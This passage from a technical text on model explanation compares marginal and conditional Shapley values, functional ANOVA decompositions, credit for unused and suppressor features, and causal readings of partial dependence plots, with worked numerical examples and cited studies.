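The joint effect changes sign in the conditional column. Dropping the product term from the model shows why. For $f = x_1 + 2x_2$, the prediction at $(1, 1)$ is 3 and the average is 0. The PD curves have heights 1 and 2, so the marginal joint effect is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0, as expected for a model without an interaction. The M-plots have heights 2.6 and 2.8, so the conditional joint effect is 3 − 2.6 − 2.8 = −2.4. Each M-plot already includes part of the other feature's effect, 1.6 in the curve of $x_1$ and 0.8 in the curve of $x_2$. Adding the two curves counts these parts twice,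 and the joint effect subtracts the extra 2.4.

The product term then adds only 0.2 to the conditional joint effect, which brings it to −2.2. The coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is +1, so this negative value does not mean that the two features weaken each other inside the model. A negative conditional interaction can mean that the features carry overlapping information, that the model combines them antagonistically, or both, and these cases can't be distinguished from the number alone.

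### Shapley values as equal shares

Pure effects give the Shapley value a much simpler form than the average over orders. Each pure effect is split equally among the features involved in it:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|}.$$

In the running example, $x_1$ receives 0.2 + 1.8/2 = 1.1 under marginal imputation and 2.6 − 2.2/2 = 1.5 under conditional imputation.

Gevaert and Saeys (2022), in *PDD-SHAP*, give a short proof that uses only the four Shapley axioms. It splits the value function into a sum of games, one for each set $V$. The game for $V$ is worth $f_V$ once every feature in $V$ is known and zero before that. Features outside $V$ never change its value, so by Dummy they receive zero. The features in $V$ are interchangeable, so by Symmetry they receive equal shares, which by Efficiency add up to $f_V$. Each feature in $V$ therefore receives $f_V/|V|$, and by Linearity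 a feature's shares from all the games add up to its Shapley value.

The proof does not depend on how the terms $f_V$ were obtained. In *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, Bordt and von Luxburg (2022) extend this to a one-to-one correspondence between value functions and ways of writing the model as a sum of terms. It covers value functions that return the model's own prediction when all features are known and that depend only on the values of the known features. The value of a coalition is the total of all the terms that use only its features. A function with interactions can be written as a sum in infinitely many ways, since one can always move part of a joint term into a single-feature term and compensate elsewhere. Choosing between marginal and conditional imputation means choosing one of these sums.

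The marginal version has an advantage for readers who want to recover the model's formula. If the model is a sum of single-feature curves, the marginal decomposition has no joint terms, and each feature's marginal Shapley value is its own curve, centred at zero. Bordt and von Luxburg prove this however the features depend on each other. For conditional Shapley values they need independent features, and they show that this requirement cannot be dropped. In the running example without its product term, the marginal Shapley values at $(1, 1)$ are 1 and 2, matching the model's two terms, while the conditional ones are 1.4 and 1.6.

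Bordt and von Luxburg also checked the marginal result in practice. They trained an additive model on US survey data about commuting and computed Shapley values with Kernel SHAP, a standard program that approximates the marginal version of these values. For the feature they plotted, the values lay almost exactly on the curve the model had learned.

When a model has interactions, a feature's Shapley value can't be read from that feature's curve alone, because it includes shares of joint effects that depend on other features' values. The separate effects also can't be recovered from the Shapley value, which is only their total. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2022) gives an example with the model $x_1 + x_2 + 2x_1x_2$ and two standardized features with a correlation of 0.3. At the point $(1, -0.7)$, the marginal Shapley value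 of $x_1$ is zero even though $x_1$ affects the prediction, because its pure effect of 0.4 and its half of the joint effect, −0.4, cancel.

From examples like this, Hiabu and colleagues conclude that local explanations cannot be meaningful when features are correlated unless they list all interactions. But the cancellation also occurs with independent features, where the same model gives $x_1$ a Shapley value of zero at $(1, -1)$. The example is a good reason to report pure effects alongside Shapley values whenever a model has strong interactions, whether or not its features are correlated.

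Under Hiabu and colleagues' marginal decomposition, the PD curve of a feature is the constant plus the feature's main effect. Deleting every term that involves a given feature leaves the PD function of the remaining features. They propose this as a way to remove a protected feature, such as gender, from a fitted model. In the running example, deleting the terms with $x_2$ leaves $0.8 + (x_1 - 0.8) = x_1$. The new model doesn't use $x_2$, but its predictions still have a correlation of 0.8 with $x_2$.

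There are as many pure effects as coalitions, so they are practical to use only if most joint effects are small. Gevaert and Saeys trained small decision trees to approximate the pure effects of boosted tree models on five data sets. On most of them, the effects of single features and pairs were enough to reproduce the ordinary marginal Shapley values with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) close to 0.9 or higher. On the abalone data set, adding the effects of larger groups of features still improved the match.

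Joint effects of many features are also hard to estimate, since each one is an alternating sum of many estimated averages. Bordt and von Luxburg tested this with a checkerboard function, whose only pure effect involves all of its features. They could estimate this effect precisely for three features. With seven, they could detect it reliably but not estimate it precisely, even with up to a million samples per average. Too few samples also produced spurious effects of smaller feature sets.

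### Learning a feature first or last

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over all the positions at which it can become known. Two simpler measures use only one position each. The *pure effect* is the feature's contribution when it becomes known first, $v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)$, and the *full effect* is its contribution when it becomes known last, $v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$. The pure effect contains none of the decomposition's joint terms that involve the feature, while the full effect contains all of them at full weight. Fumagalli and colleagues call the Shapley value a *partial effect* because it contains a share of each of these terms.

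| Contribution at (1, 1) | $x_1$, marginal | $x_2$, marginal | $x_1$, conditional | $x_2$, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure (known first) | 0.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Partial (Shapley value) | 1.1 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| Full (known last) | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The marginal contributions grow from top to bottom because the model multiplies the features and both are positive. The conditional contributions shrink because learning $x_1$ first also provides a good deal of information about $x_2$, while learning it last adds only what was not already known from $x_2$.

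Many explanation methods differ mainly in which of these measures they use. Subtracting the average prediction from a PD plot gives pure effects under marginal imputation, and subtracting it from an M-plot gives them under conditional imputation. Covering part of an image and recording the change in the prediction measures that part's full effect.

The choice can reverse the sign of an explanation even when the imputation stays the same. Fumagalli and colleagues explained a language model's rating of the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable", replacing absent words with a blank token. The word "but" had a negative pure effect because it suggests a reservation on its own. Its Shapley value was positive because it had strong positive joint effects with "bad" and with "enjoyable".

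To see how correlation changes each measure, Fumagalli and colleagues ran a simulation with four normally distributed features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. Every pair had the same correlation, which they set to 0, 0.5 or 0.9. The outcome followed

$$2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3$$

plus a little noise, so the fourth feature played no part. They drew 10,000 data points, fitted a linear model that had the correct terms, and explained its prediction at $(1, 1, 1, 1)$, repeating the procedure 30 times. For conditional imputation they used the true conditional distributions, which removes one source of error that real applications have.

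The fitted models explained more than 99% of the variance, so the effects for the true function closely approximate the results. At a correlation of 0.9, those effects are as follows.

| Feature | Pure, marginal | Shapley, marginal | Full, marginal | Pure, conditional | Shapley, conditional | Full, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 2.00 | 2.38 | 4.00 | 6.50 | 1.81 | 0.14 |
| $x_2$ | 2.00 | 2.38 | 4.00 | 6.50 | 1.81 | 0.14 |
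| $x_3$ | 2.90 | 2.33 | 3.00 | 6.50 | 1.79 | 0.11 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6.37 | 1.68 | 0 |

When the features are uncorrelated, the two kinds of imputation agree, giving pure effects of 2, 2, 2 and 0, Shapley values of 2.83, 2.83, 2.33 and 0, and full effects of 4, 4, 3 and 0. As the correlation rises, the conditional pure effect of the unused feature $x_4$ increases from 0 to 3.5 and then to 6.37, almost level with the others. At a correlation of 0.9, each feature alone is nearly as informative about the prediction as any other. The conditional full effects shrink because three known features nearly determine the fourth, and that of $x_1$ falls from 4 to 1 and then to 0.14.

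The marginal results also change, but much less. When only $x_3$ is known, marginal imputation draws $x_1$ and $x_2$ jointly, so their correlation enters through the product $x_1x_2x_3$ and raises the pure effect of $x_3$ from 2 to 2.9. For the true function, the Shapley value of $x_3$ is 2.33 at every correlation, although Fumagalli and colleagues write that the correlation affects it too. The Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ do fall.

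Conditional Shapley values give the unused feature 1.68 of the 7.1 units to be divided, almost a quarter. Supporters of the two averages disagree mainly about whether that is an error or useful information.

### Decompositions for dependent features

In the classical functional ANOVA, which goes back to Wassily Hoeffding in 1948, the features are independent. Every term except the constant then has mean zero, and the terms are uncorrelated with each other. The variance of the model is therefore the sum of the variances of its terms, so each term has a definite share of the total.

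Neither the marginal nor the conditional decomposition keeps this property when features are correlated. The model in the running example has a variance of 9.84. The terms of its marginal decomposition, $x_1 - 0.8$, $2x_2 - 0.8$ and $x_1x_2 + 0.8$, have variances of 1, 4 and 1.64, which add up to 6.64. The variances of the terms in the conditional decomposition add up to about 23.1.

The latest version of *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026), a paper first released in 2022, separates two claims that earlier versions had not. A Shapley value always splits into equal shares of Harsanyi dividends, but reading those dividends as functional ANOVA effects requires independent features, or at least averages computed as if the features were independent. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) likewise treats the terms as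 uncorrelated when features are independent, but generally not when features are correlated.

A weaker requirement can still be met when features are dependent. The *generalized functional ANOVA*, which Giles Hooker formulated in 2007, requires each term to be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. A joint term for $x_1$ and $x_2$ then cannot contain anything that a curve in $x_1$ alone or in $x_2$ alone could capture. The conditional joint effect in the running example does not meet this requirement, because its average still varies with $x_1$.

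Until recently, this decomposition was mostly defined as the solution of an optimization problem, without a formula for its terms. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) give a formula for continuous features in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. They build the term for a set $S$ from products of Legendre polynomials, a standard family of polynomials that each average to zero over the interval from −1 to 1, and divide every product by the density of the features in $S$. This division makes the term for $S$ uncorrelated with the term for any smaller set inside it, because the density cancels in the correlation and the polynomial in a feature outside the smaller set integrates to zero. Estimating the decomposition then only requires finding coefficients by least squares. Ferrere and colleagues had already solved the case of categorical features in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical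 Inputs Models* (2026).

The formula assumes features with a limited range, so it doesn't cover the normal distributions of the running example, but there the requirement is simple enough to solve directly. The joint term is

$$x_1x_2 - 0.488\,(x_1^2 + x_2^2) + 0.176,$$

and the single-feature terms are $x_1 + 0.488(x_1^2 - 1)$ and $2x_2 + 0.488(x_2^2 - 1)$. At $(1, 1)$ the pure effects are 1 for $x_1$, 2 for $x_2$ and 0.2 for the pair, on top of the constant 0.8. Splitting the joint effect equally gives 1.1 and 2.1, the same as the marginal Shapley values. The agreement holds only where $x_1$ and $x_2$ have the same size, and elsewhere the two methods differ.

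Without the product term, the generalized decomposition returns $x_1$ and $2x_2$ with no joint effect. The conditional interaction of −2.4 comes from applying inclusion and exclusion to conditional expectations, so a method can take correlation into account without reporting it. However, the value function that matches the generalized decomposition is neither a marginal nor a conditional average prediction. It gives the coalition $\{1\}$ a value of 1.8, between the marginal 1 and the conditional 3.4, and this value cannot be read as what the model predicts when only $x_1$ is known.

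Ferrere and colleagues tested their estimator on six real data sets and several types of model. Single-feature terms, with pairs added where needed, explained at least 85% of the variance in every model's predictions. In a constructed example with three dependent features, one of which the target function did not use, their formula gave the correct single-feature curves. Kernel SHAP and four other established methods produced nearly the same curves and attributed almost no effect to the unused feature.

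The estimator's accuracy in general has not yet been worked out. The theory requires the data density to be positive everywhere in the range of the features. The French insurance data violate this condition, since no driver under 25 has the lowest bonus-malus level.

### The same choice in global explanations

All the games so far concern one prediction. Fumagalli and colleagues call the two global versions mentioned earlier the *sensitivity game*, which is based on the variance of the expected prediction, and the *risk game*, which is based on the prediction error.

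For the running example, the sensitivity game divides the variance of 9.84 between the two features. Marginal imputation gives $\{1\}$ a value of 1 and $\{2\}$ a value of 4, the variances of the two PD curves. The resulting Shapley values are 3.42 for $x_1$ and 6.42 for $x_2$. Conditional imputation uses the variances of the M-plots instead, 8.04 and 9.12, which give Shapley values of 4.38 and 5.46. As with the single prediction, the two features' Shapley values are closer together under conditional imputation.

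The risk game includes *permutation feature importance*, one of the oldest measures of importance. This measure shuffles one column of the data, which breaks its link with all the other columns, and records how much the model's error rises. In the framework of Fumagalli and colleagues, this is the full effect of the feature under marginal imputation. *Conditional feature importance* replaces the column with values drawn conditional on the other features, and is the full effect under conditional imputation.

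Suppose the outcome in the running example equals $f(x)$ exactly and the error is the mean squared difference. The table shows how much the error rises when one feature is averaged out and the other stays known.

| Absent feature | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 3.28 | 0.72 |
| $x_2$ | 6.28 | 1.80 |

Both versions rank $x_2$ first, but the conditional importances are several times smaller because the remaining feature carries much of the missing one's information. The framework averages the predictions before it computes the error. Programs for permutation importance usually compute the error of each shuffled row instead, which gives larger values. For $x_1$, these are 5.28 for marginal importance and 1.44 for conditional importance, so the gap is still wide.

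SAGE, which computes Shapley values for the risk game, has the same mismatch as the original SHAP. According to Fumagalli and colleagues, its definition uses conditional expectations, but its usual implementation uses marginal ones.

Marginal imputation can also make a useful feature look harmful in the risk game. Fumagalli and colleagues trained a neural network to predict house prices in California and measured the pure effects of latitude and longitude. Both were negative, so the network predicted prices less accurately with one coordinate known than with neither. When only the latitude is known, marginal imputation pairs it with longitudes from all over the state, and many of the resulting points lie in the ocean or outside California. The joint effect of the two coordinates was strongly positive, because together they locate the house.

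## Whether a feature the model ignores should receive credit

In the simulation by Fumagalli and colleagues, conditional Shapley values gave almost a quarter of the credit to a feature that the model did not use. Janzing and colleagues reduce this problem to a model with two binary features,

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1.$$

The two features are always equal in the data, and the pairs (0, 0) and (1, 1) each have probability 1/2. The average prediction is therefore 1/2.

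| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | 1/2 | $x_1$ |
| both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

The columns differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. Marginal imputation draws $x_1$ from the whole population, so the average prediction stays at 1/2. Under conditional imputation, $x_2$ reveals $x_1$ and therefore the prediction. In that case $x_2$ adds $x_1 - 1/2$ if it becomes known first and nothing if it becomes known second, so its Shapley value is

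$$\phi_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(x_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot 0 = \frac{x_1}{2} - \frac{1}{4}.$$

This is 1/4 for the pair (1, 1) and −1/4 for the pair (0, 0), which is half the difference between the prediction and the average. The other half goes to $x_1$, the only feature in the formula. Under marginal imputation, $x_2$ adds nothing whether it is added first or second, so its Shapley value is 0.

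The features need not be exact copies for this to happen. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, derives the conditional Shapley values of a linear model $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$ whose features have mean 0, variance 1 and correlation $\rho$. The first feature receives

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1 - \beta_1x_2).$$

If the model does not use $x_1$, then $\beta_1 = 0$, but the term $\rho\beta_2x_1/2$ remains in the credit given to $x_1$. For $f = 2x_2$ and the running example's correlation of 0.8, $x_1$ receives 0.8 of the 2 units to be divided at the point (1, 1).

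The result is stranger at (1, 0), where the prediction and the average are both 0. The marginal Shapley values are zero for both features. The conditional values are +0.8 for $x_1$ and −0.8 for $x_2$, because learning $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected prediction to 1.6 and learning $x_2 = 0$ brings it back to 0. Someone who reads these values as a description of the model would conclude that two features push the prediction in opposite directions, although the formula contains only one.

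### Two Dummy axioms

Janzing and colleagues point out that the Dummy axiom concerns the value function $v$, not the model $f$, so conditional Shapley values can credit a feature the model ignores without breaking the axiom. In their example, adding $x_2$ to the empty coalition changes the conditional value from 1/2 to $x_1$, so $x_2$ is not a dummy in the game even though changing it never changes $f$.

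Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state a Dummy axiom for the model itself. Feature $i$ is a dummy in $f$ if

$$f(x_i, x_{N \setminus i}) = f(x_i', x_{N \setminus i})$$

for any two values $x_i$ and $x_i'$ and every combination of the other features, and a dummy in $f$ must receive zero. Marginal Shapley values always satisfy this requirement. If $f$ does not depend on $x_i$, replacing a random draw of $x_i$ with its true value changes no prediction, and the other absent features have the same joint distribution as before. Hence $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every $S$, which makes the feature a dummy in the game as well. Conditional imputation breaks this link because knowing $x_i$ also changes the distribution of the other absent features.

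Sundararajan and Najmi tested this by predicting disease progression in 442 diabetes patients from ten features. They used the lasso, a form of linear regression that sets some coefficients to zero. The fitted model used only body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement, but conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven features too. Some of that credit may come from the estimation method. They averaged the model's predictions over patients who exactly matched the explained patient on the known features, and when all of a patient's values are unique, this gives every feature the same credit.

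*A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) finds the axiom for $f$ less meaningful than it looks, since most fitted models use every available feature to some degree. The lasso model with seven unused features is a counterexample. The problem also arises when a coefficient is small but not zero, because in Rozenfeld's formula a feature with a tiny coefficient receives almost the same conditional credit as an unused one.

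*Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) proposes a weaker axiom, which requires zero credit only if neither the model nor the density of the data changes with the feature. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the density does change with $x_2$, so the weaker axiom allows $x_2$ some credit. The disagreement is over what to explain, since the stronger axiom fits an explanation of $f$ alone and the weaker one fits an explanation of $f$ together with the population.

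The stronger axiom also does not by itself justify choosing the marginal expectation over a baseline, because baseline imputation satisfies it too. Sundararajan and Najmi even use it to argue for baselines. They prove that, under minor technical conditions, baseline Shapley values are the only ones that satisfy Dummy, Linearity and Symmetry, all stated for $f$, together with two further axioms. One requires that changing a feature's units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, leaves its credit unchanged. The other requires that, if the model's output never falls as a feature increases, raising that feature's value never lowers its credit.

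### The causal argument for the marginal expectation

Janzing and colleagues give such an argument. It uses the *do-operator* from computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causality. $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X = x)]$ is the average of $Y$ when someone sets $X$ to $x$, whereas $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X = x]$ is the average among cases where $X$ happens to be $x$. The argument has three premises.

1. A model's inputs cause its output. This concerns only the computation, so $Y$ here is the number the model returns and not the real outcome it predicts.
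2. To ask what the known features contribute is to ask what happens when someone sets those inputs to $x_S$. This is an intervention.
3. An intervention on some inputs leaves the others unaffected, so they keep their natural joint distribution.

It follows that

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})],$$

and the right-hand side is the marginal expectation.

The third premise may look doubtful, since income and savings affect each other in real life. Janzing and colleagues respond by distinguishing a person's true features from the values entered into the model. The intervention cuts only the link between the true income and the income field, so the argument requires no assumption about how income and savings influence each other. Because the intervention leaves the links among the absent features intact, those features should be drawn from their joint distribution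 rather than separately.

The argument depends mainly on its second premise. Someone might want to know what prediction to expect after learning a person's income. That question is not about an intervention, and the conditional expectation is the correct answer to it by definition. The argument shows which average describes the model's response to its inputs, but it cannot show that every explanation should describe that response.

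Rozenfeld calls the conditional approach "fundamentally flawed". With two features, conditional Shapley values equal the average of two sets of causal attributions, one computed as if $x_1$ causes $x_2$ and the other as if $x_2$ causes $x_1$. Rozenfeld concludes from this that conditional averaging treats correlation as causation. The equality is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the values are read as causal effects. They can also be read as a record of how expectations change when features become known, which requires no assumption about causal direction.

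### Effects in the model and effects in the world

The causal argument says nothing about what would happen if a person's income really rose. Zhao and Hastie (2019), in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*, examine when a PD plot can answer that kind of question. They start from the observation that the PD formula matches Pearl's *back-door adjustment*, a formula for estimating causal effects from data without an experiment:

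$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = \int \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_S = x_S, X_{\bar S} = z]\,p(z)\,dz.$$

Here $Y$ is the real outcome. If the model predicts the average outcome accurately, then $f(x_S, z)$ can replace the expectation inside the integral, which turns the right-hand side into the PD function. The formula gives the causal effect under two conditions:

- None of the other features is an effect of $X_S$.
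- The other features block every *back-door path*, a chain of causal links between $X_S$ and $Y$ that starts with an arrow into $X_S$. Such paths usually arise from a common cause. Heavy industry, for example, might both pollute an area and lower its house prices, and comparing areas with the same amount of industry blocks that path.

Adding features to the model does not always help with the second condition, because an added feature may be a *collider*, a variable with two causes. Holding a collider fixed can create an association between its causes.

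Zhao and Hastie illustrate the difference between a predictive and a causal relation with students whose hours of study determine their grades. A teacher can fit a regression that predicts hours from grades. The PD curve of that regression rises, correctly showing that the regression predicts more hours for a higher grade. But giving a student extra points will not change how long that student studied.

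Zhao and Hastie then apply the conditions to house prices in 506 areas of Boston. Air pollution is probably an effect of the other recorded variables and not a cause of them, so the first condition is plausible, but the second is an assumption. The PD curves of three models suggest that prices hardly change as the concentration of nitrogen oxides rises to about 0.67 parts per 10 million, and then drop. Zhao and Hastie leave open whether pollution causes this drop or an unrecorded factor affects both pollution and prices.

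Distance to the city's employment centres, by contrast, fails the first condition, because location can affect other features, such as the crime rate. Hardly anything else in the data could cause an area's location, so Zhao and Hastie take the ordinary relation between distance and price, in which prices rise with distance, as an estimate of the total effect. In the ICE curves of a random forest, the predicted price instead falls with distance, mainly very close to the centres. This suggests that buyers pay more to live near the centre when areas are otherwise alike, but that central areas have other drawbacks that lower their prices.

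An M-plot of an accurate model follows the relation between distance and price observed in the data. The conditional average here estimates the total effect of moving an area further out, while the marginal average leaves out the part of that effect that works through other features. Zhao and Hastie treat PD plots as a source of causal hypotheses and warn against using them in place of an experiment or a carefully designed observational study.

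### Experiments with a built-in answer

Janzing and colleagues also compared the two averages numerically. They used linear models $f(x) = \alpha_0 + \sum_j \alpha_jx_j$, for which

$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = \sum_j \alpha_j\,(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j]).$$

They took each term of this sum as the correct credit for its feature and measured how far the Shapley values were from it.

The first experiments used simulated, normally distributed features with random correlations and random coefficients. One setting had three features, including one with a coefficient of zero, and another had ten, including three with coefficients of zero. The three-feature experiment had 1,000 runs with 1,000 data points each. A further experiment used 10,299 records of smartphone sensor data with 561 features. In each of 1,000 runs, Janzing and colleagues picked four features at random, trained a linear model to predict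 one from the other three, and explained its prediction for a random record. They computed the marginal values with the SHAP software and the conditional values with *shapr*.

Janzing and colleagues present the marginal values' closer match to the chosen standard as numerical evidence for the marginal expectation. But for a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is exactly $\alpha_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, whatever the correlations, as Chen and colleagues also note. The marginal method could therefore differ from the standard only through sampling error. Its results were most precise for features with a coefficient of zero, where there is no sampling error.

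The experiments measure how far conditional Shapley values depart from marginal ones in practice. They provide no independent evidence about which is right, because someone who thinks a correlated feature deserves credit would reject the model's coefficients as the standard. Janzing and colleagues justify that standard on the grounds that each coefficient describes what the model does with its feature, but this repeats the causal argument.

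### Indirect influence

*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes the dispute over unused features as a debate about *indirect influence*. A feature the model ignores may be a good proxy for one it uses. In redlining, for instance, lenders refused loans to people from certain neighbourhoods, and neighbourhood stood in for race. The formula for such a decision need not contain race, so a method that gives race zero credit describes the formula correctly but does not reveal the pattern an investigator would be looking for.

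Chen and colleagues show this kind of credit in a real model. Using US health survey data on 25,535 people, they built a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, systolic blood pressure and waist circumference. Body mass index (BMI) was available, but they left it out. BMI's marginal Shapley values were zero for everyone. When they included BMI among the features they were explaining, its conditional values were not zero, and the other features became relatively less important.

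They suggest that conditional values could reveal when a model depends on a sensitive attribute through its correlations with other features. Sundararajan and Najmi argue instead that when a model is forbidden to use an attribute and doesn't use it, conditional credit could lead an auditor to conclude wrongly that the model is sensitive to it.

The two audits test for different things. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) distinguishes several senses in which a feature can be irrelevant. A feature is *functionally* irrelevant if the prediction function does not depend on it, and *statistically* irrelevant if it is independent of the quantity of interest. The paper points out that demographic parity, a common fairness criterion, requires the prediction to be statistically independent of the protected attribute. Deleting the attribute from the model makes it functionally irrelevant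 but does not guarantee parity. A zero marginal Shapley value therefore cannot show that a model meets this criterion.

Conditional Shapley values are not the best tool for finding proxies for a feature the model ignores. Chen and colleagues concede that a simple analysis of correlations can also find them. The M-plot is even more direct because it shows the average prediction for each group. In the example of Janzing and colleagues, the average prediction is 0 for people with $x_2 = 0$ and 1 for people with $x_2 = 1$, a gap of 1. The conditional Shapley values of $x_2$ are −1/4 and 1/4, a gap of only 1/2, because $x_1$ receives an equal share of the credit.

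### Credit depends on the list of features

That share depends on how many related features the explanation includes. Kumar and colleagues consider a data set with features $A$ and $B$, then add $C$, an exact copy of $B$. The copy adds no information, but it changes the conditional Shapley values of all the features, because $A$ now becomes known before both copies in only a third of the orders, whereas it became known before $B$ in half of them.

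Adding an unused copy of $x_2$ to the running example gives these conditional Shapley values at the point (1, 1):

| Features in the explanation | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Copy of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1.50 | 1.70 | – |
| $x_1$, $x_2$ and the copy | 1.13 | 1.03 | 1.03 |

The model and its predictions are the same in both rows. The conditional values give $x_2$ slightly more credit than $x_1$ without the copy and slightly less with it. The marginal values stay at 1.1 and 2.1, and the copy gets zero. Kumar and colleagues observe that two fairness audits of effectively the same model could therefore produce different numbers, depending on whether the auditor counts a sensitive feature and its proxy as separate players.

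The dependence of credit on the list of features also explains another criticism of conditional Shapley values. Sundararajan and Najmi claim that these values violate Linearity for $f$, but their example uses different lists for different models. They explain the predictions of $f_1 = y^2$, $f_2 = x$ and their sum at $x = y = 5$, a very rare combination in their data. With $y$ as the only feature for $f_1$ and $x$ as the only feature for $f_2$, $y$ receives 22.5 for $f_1$ and nothing for $f_2$. They use both features only for the sum, where $y$ receives 13.25. If all three explanations include both features, $y$ receives 11.25 for $f_1$ and 2 for $f_2$, which add up to 13.25 as Linearity requires, and Linearity holds in the same way for any fixed list of features.

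A corresponding weakness of marginal values is that they can differ between models that give the same output for every real person. Suppose one model returns $x_1$, another returns $x_2$, and the two features are always equal. Marginal imputation gives all the credit to $x_1$ for the first model and to $x_2$ for the second, while conditional imputation gives both models the same explanation. An engineer who plans to change the code needs to know which feature it reads, but someone affected by the decisions may have little use for the distinction, since it never changes the outcome.

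Kumar and colleagues conclude that the choice is a "catch-22". The conditional expectation requires modeling how the features depend on each other and deciding which features to include, while the marginal expectation requires evaluating the model on unrealistic inputs. Chen and colleagues reply that each average is meaningful for a suitable purpose. This seems right for the unused feature, since each average is correct for a different question. But conditional Shapley values still depend on which features are included, even when they suit the purpose.

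Some of the critique by Kumar and colleagues applies to Shapley values under either average. If a model multiplies $d$ independent features that each have mean zero, every feature receives $f(x)/d$, even if one value is far larger than the rest. Shapley values can also mislead people about how to change a prediction. For the model $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$ and a feature with mean 0 and variance 1, the prediction at $x = 1$ is 2 and the average prediction is 0, so the Shapley value is +2. A person at $x = 1$ might take this as a reason to increase $x$, but the prediction is already at its maximum.

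### Suppressor variables

A feature can also be useful to a model without being associated with the outcome. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) study such features in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. In their simplest example, the outcome $z$ is −1 or 1 with equal probability. The first feature is the outcome plus noise, $x_1 = z + \eta$, and the second is the noise alone, $x_2 = \eta$. This is like having two microphones, one recording a voice and the hum of a machine, and the other recording only the hum.

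The second feature says nothing about $z$ on its own. But the model

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 - x_2 = z$$

recovers the outcome perfectly by subtracting the noise. Statisticians call $x_2$ a *suppressor variable*.

If the noise has mean zero, the PD curve of $x_2$ is the line $-x_2$, because marginal imputation sets $x_2$ and averages $x_1$ over the whole population. The M-plot of $x_2$ is flat at zero, because the average of $x_1$ among cases with a given $x_2$ is also $x_2$, and the two cancel. Wilming and colleagues prove that in a more general version with noise in both features, the suppressor's PD curve slopes whenever the noise is correlated, but its M-plot is always flat.

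This is the reverse of the unused feature, whose PD curve is flat while its M-plot can slope. Conditional Shapley values give the suppressor nonzero credit even though its M-plot is flat. For example, suppose the noise is normal with variance 1, and take a case with $z = 1$ and $\eta = -1$, so that $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = -1$. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.

| Known features | Marginal value | Conditional value |
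|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1 = 0$ | 0 | 0 |
| $x_2 = -1$ | 1 | 0 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

Marginal imputation gives all the credit to the suppressor, whereas conditional imputation gives 0.5 to each feature. The credit is split because neither feature is informative about the outcome alone, but together they determine it. A nonzero conditional Shapley value can therefore mean that the model uses the feature, that the feature is correlated with others the model uses, or both.

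Wilming and colleagues propose that a feature should count as important only if it is statistically associated with the outcome. By that criterion, the M-plot is right about the suppressor, and the PD plot and both kinds of Shapley value are wrong. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) reports that several other popular explanation methods give importance to suppressors. The same problem can occur with non-linear models. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) constructs a case in which the best classifier is $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3)$ and $x_3$ is pure noise, and argues that Kernel SHAP and other local linear methods will generally give $x_3$ credit.

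Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show how such credit can mislead. In their hypothetical example, a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Diabetes raises the reading by 40 units, and each gram of carbohydrate raises it by 0.4. Breakfast size is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. Yet a large breakfast receives a negative conditional Shapley value for diabetes risk, because the food accounts for part of a high reading. A reader could take this to mean that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Glucose is a collider because diabetes and breakfast both affect it, and the two are associated only once the glucose reading is known.

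The negative credit still correctly describes how the prediction should change, because a doctor who sees a high reading and then learns about the breakfast should lower the estimated risk. It is a mistake to read the credit as a statement about what causes diabetes.

For the same reason, the criterion of Wilming and colleagues is too strict for explaining a model. In the microphone example with noise of variance 1, a classifier that uses only the sign of $x_1$ misclassifies about 16% of cases, and subtracting $x_2$ removes every error. An explanation that gave $x_2$ no importance would leave out the reason for the improvement. Martin and Haufe likewise reject measures that consider each feature alone, because a feature may matter only in combination with others. If two independent features are each −1 or 1 with equal probability and the outcome is their product, the two together determine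 the outcome even though neither is associated with it individually.

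## Averaging over inputs that do not occur

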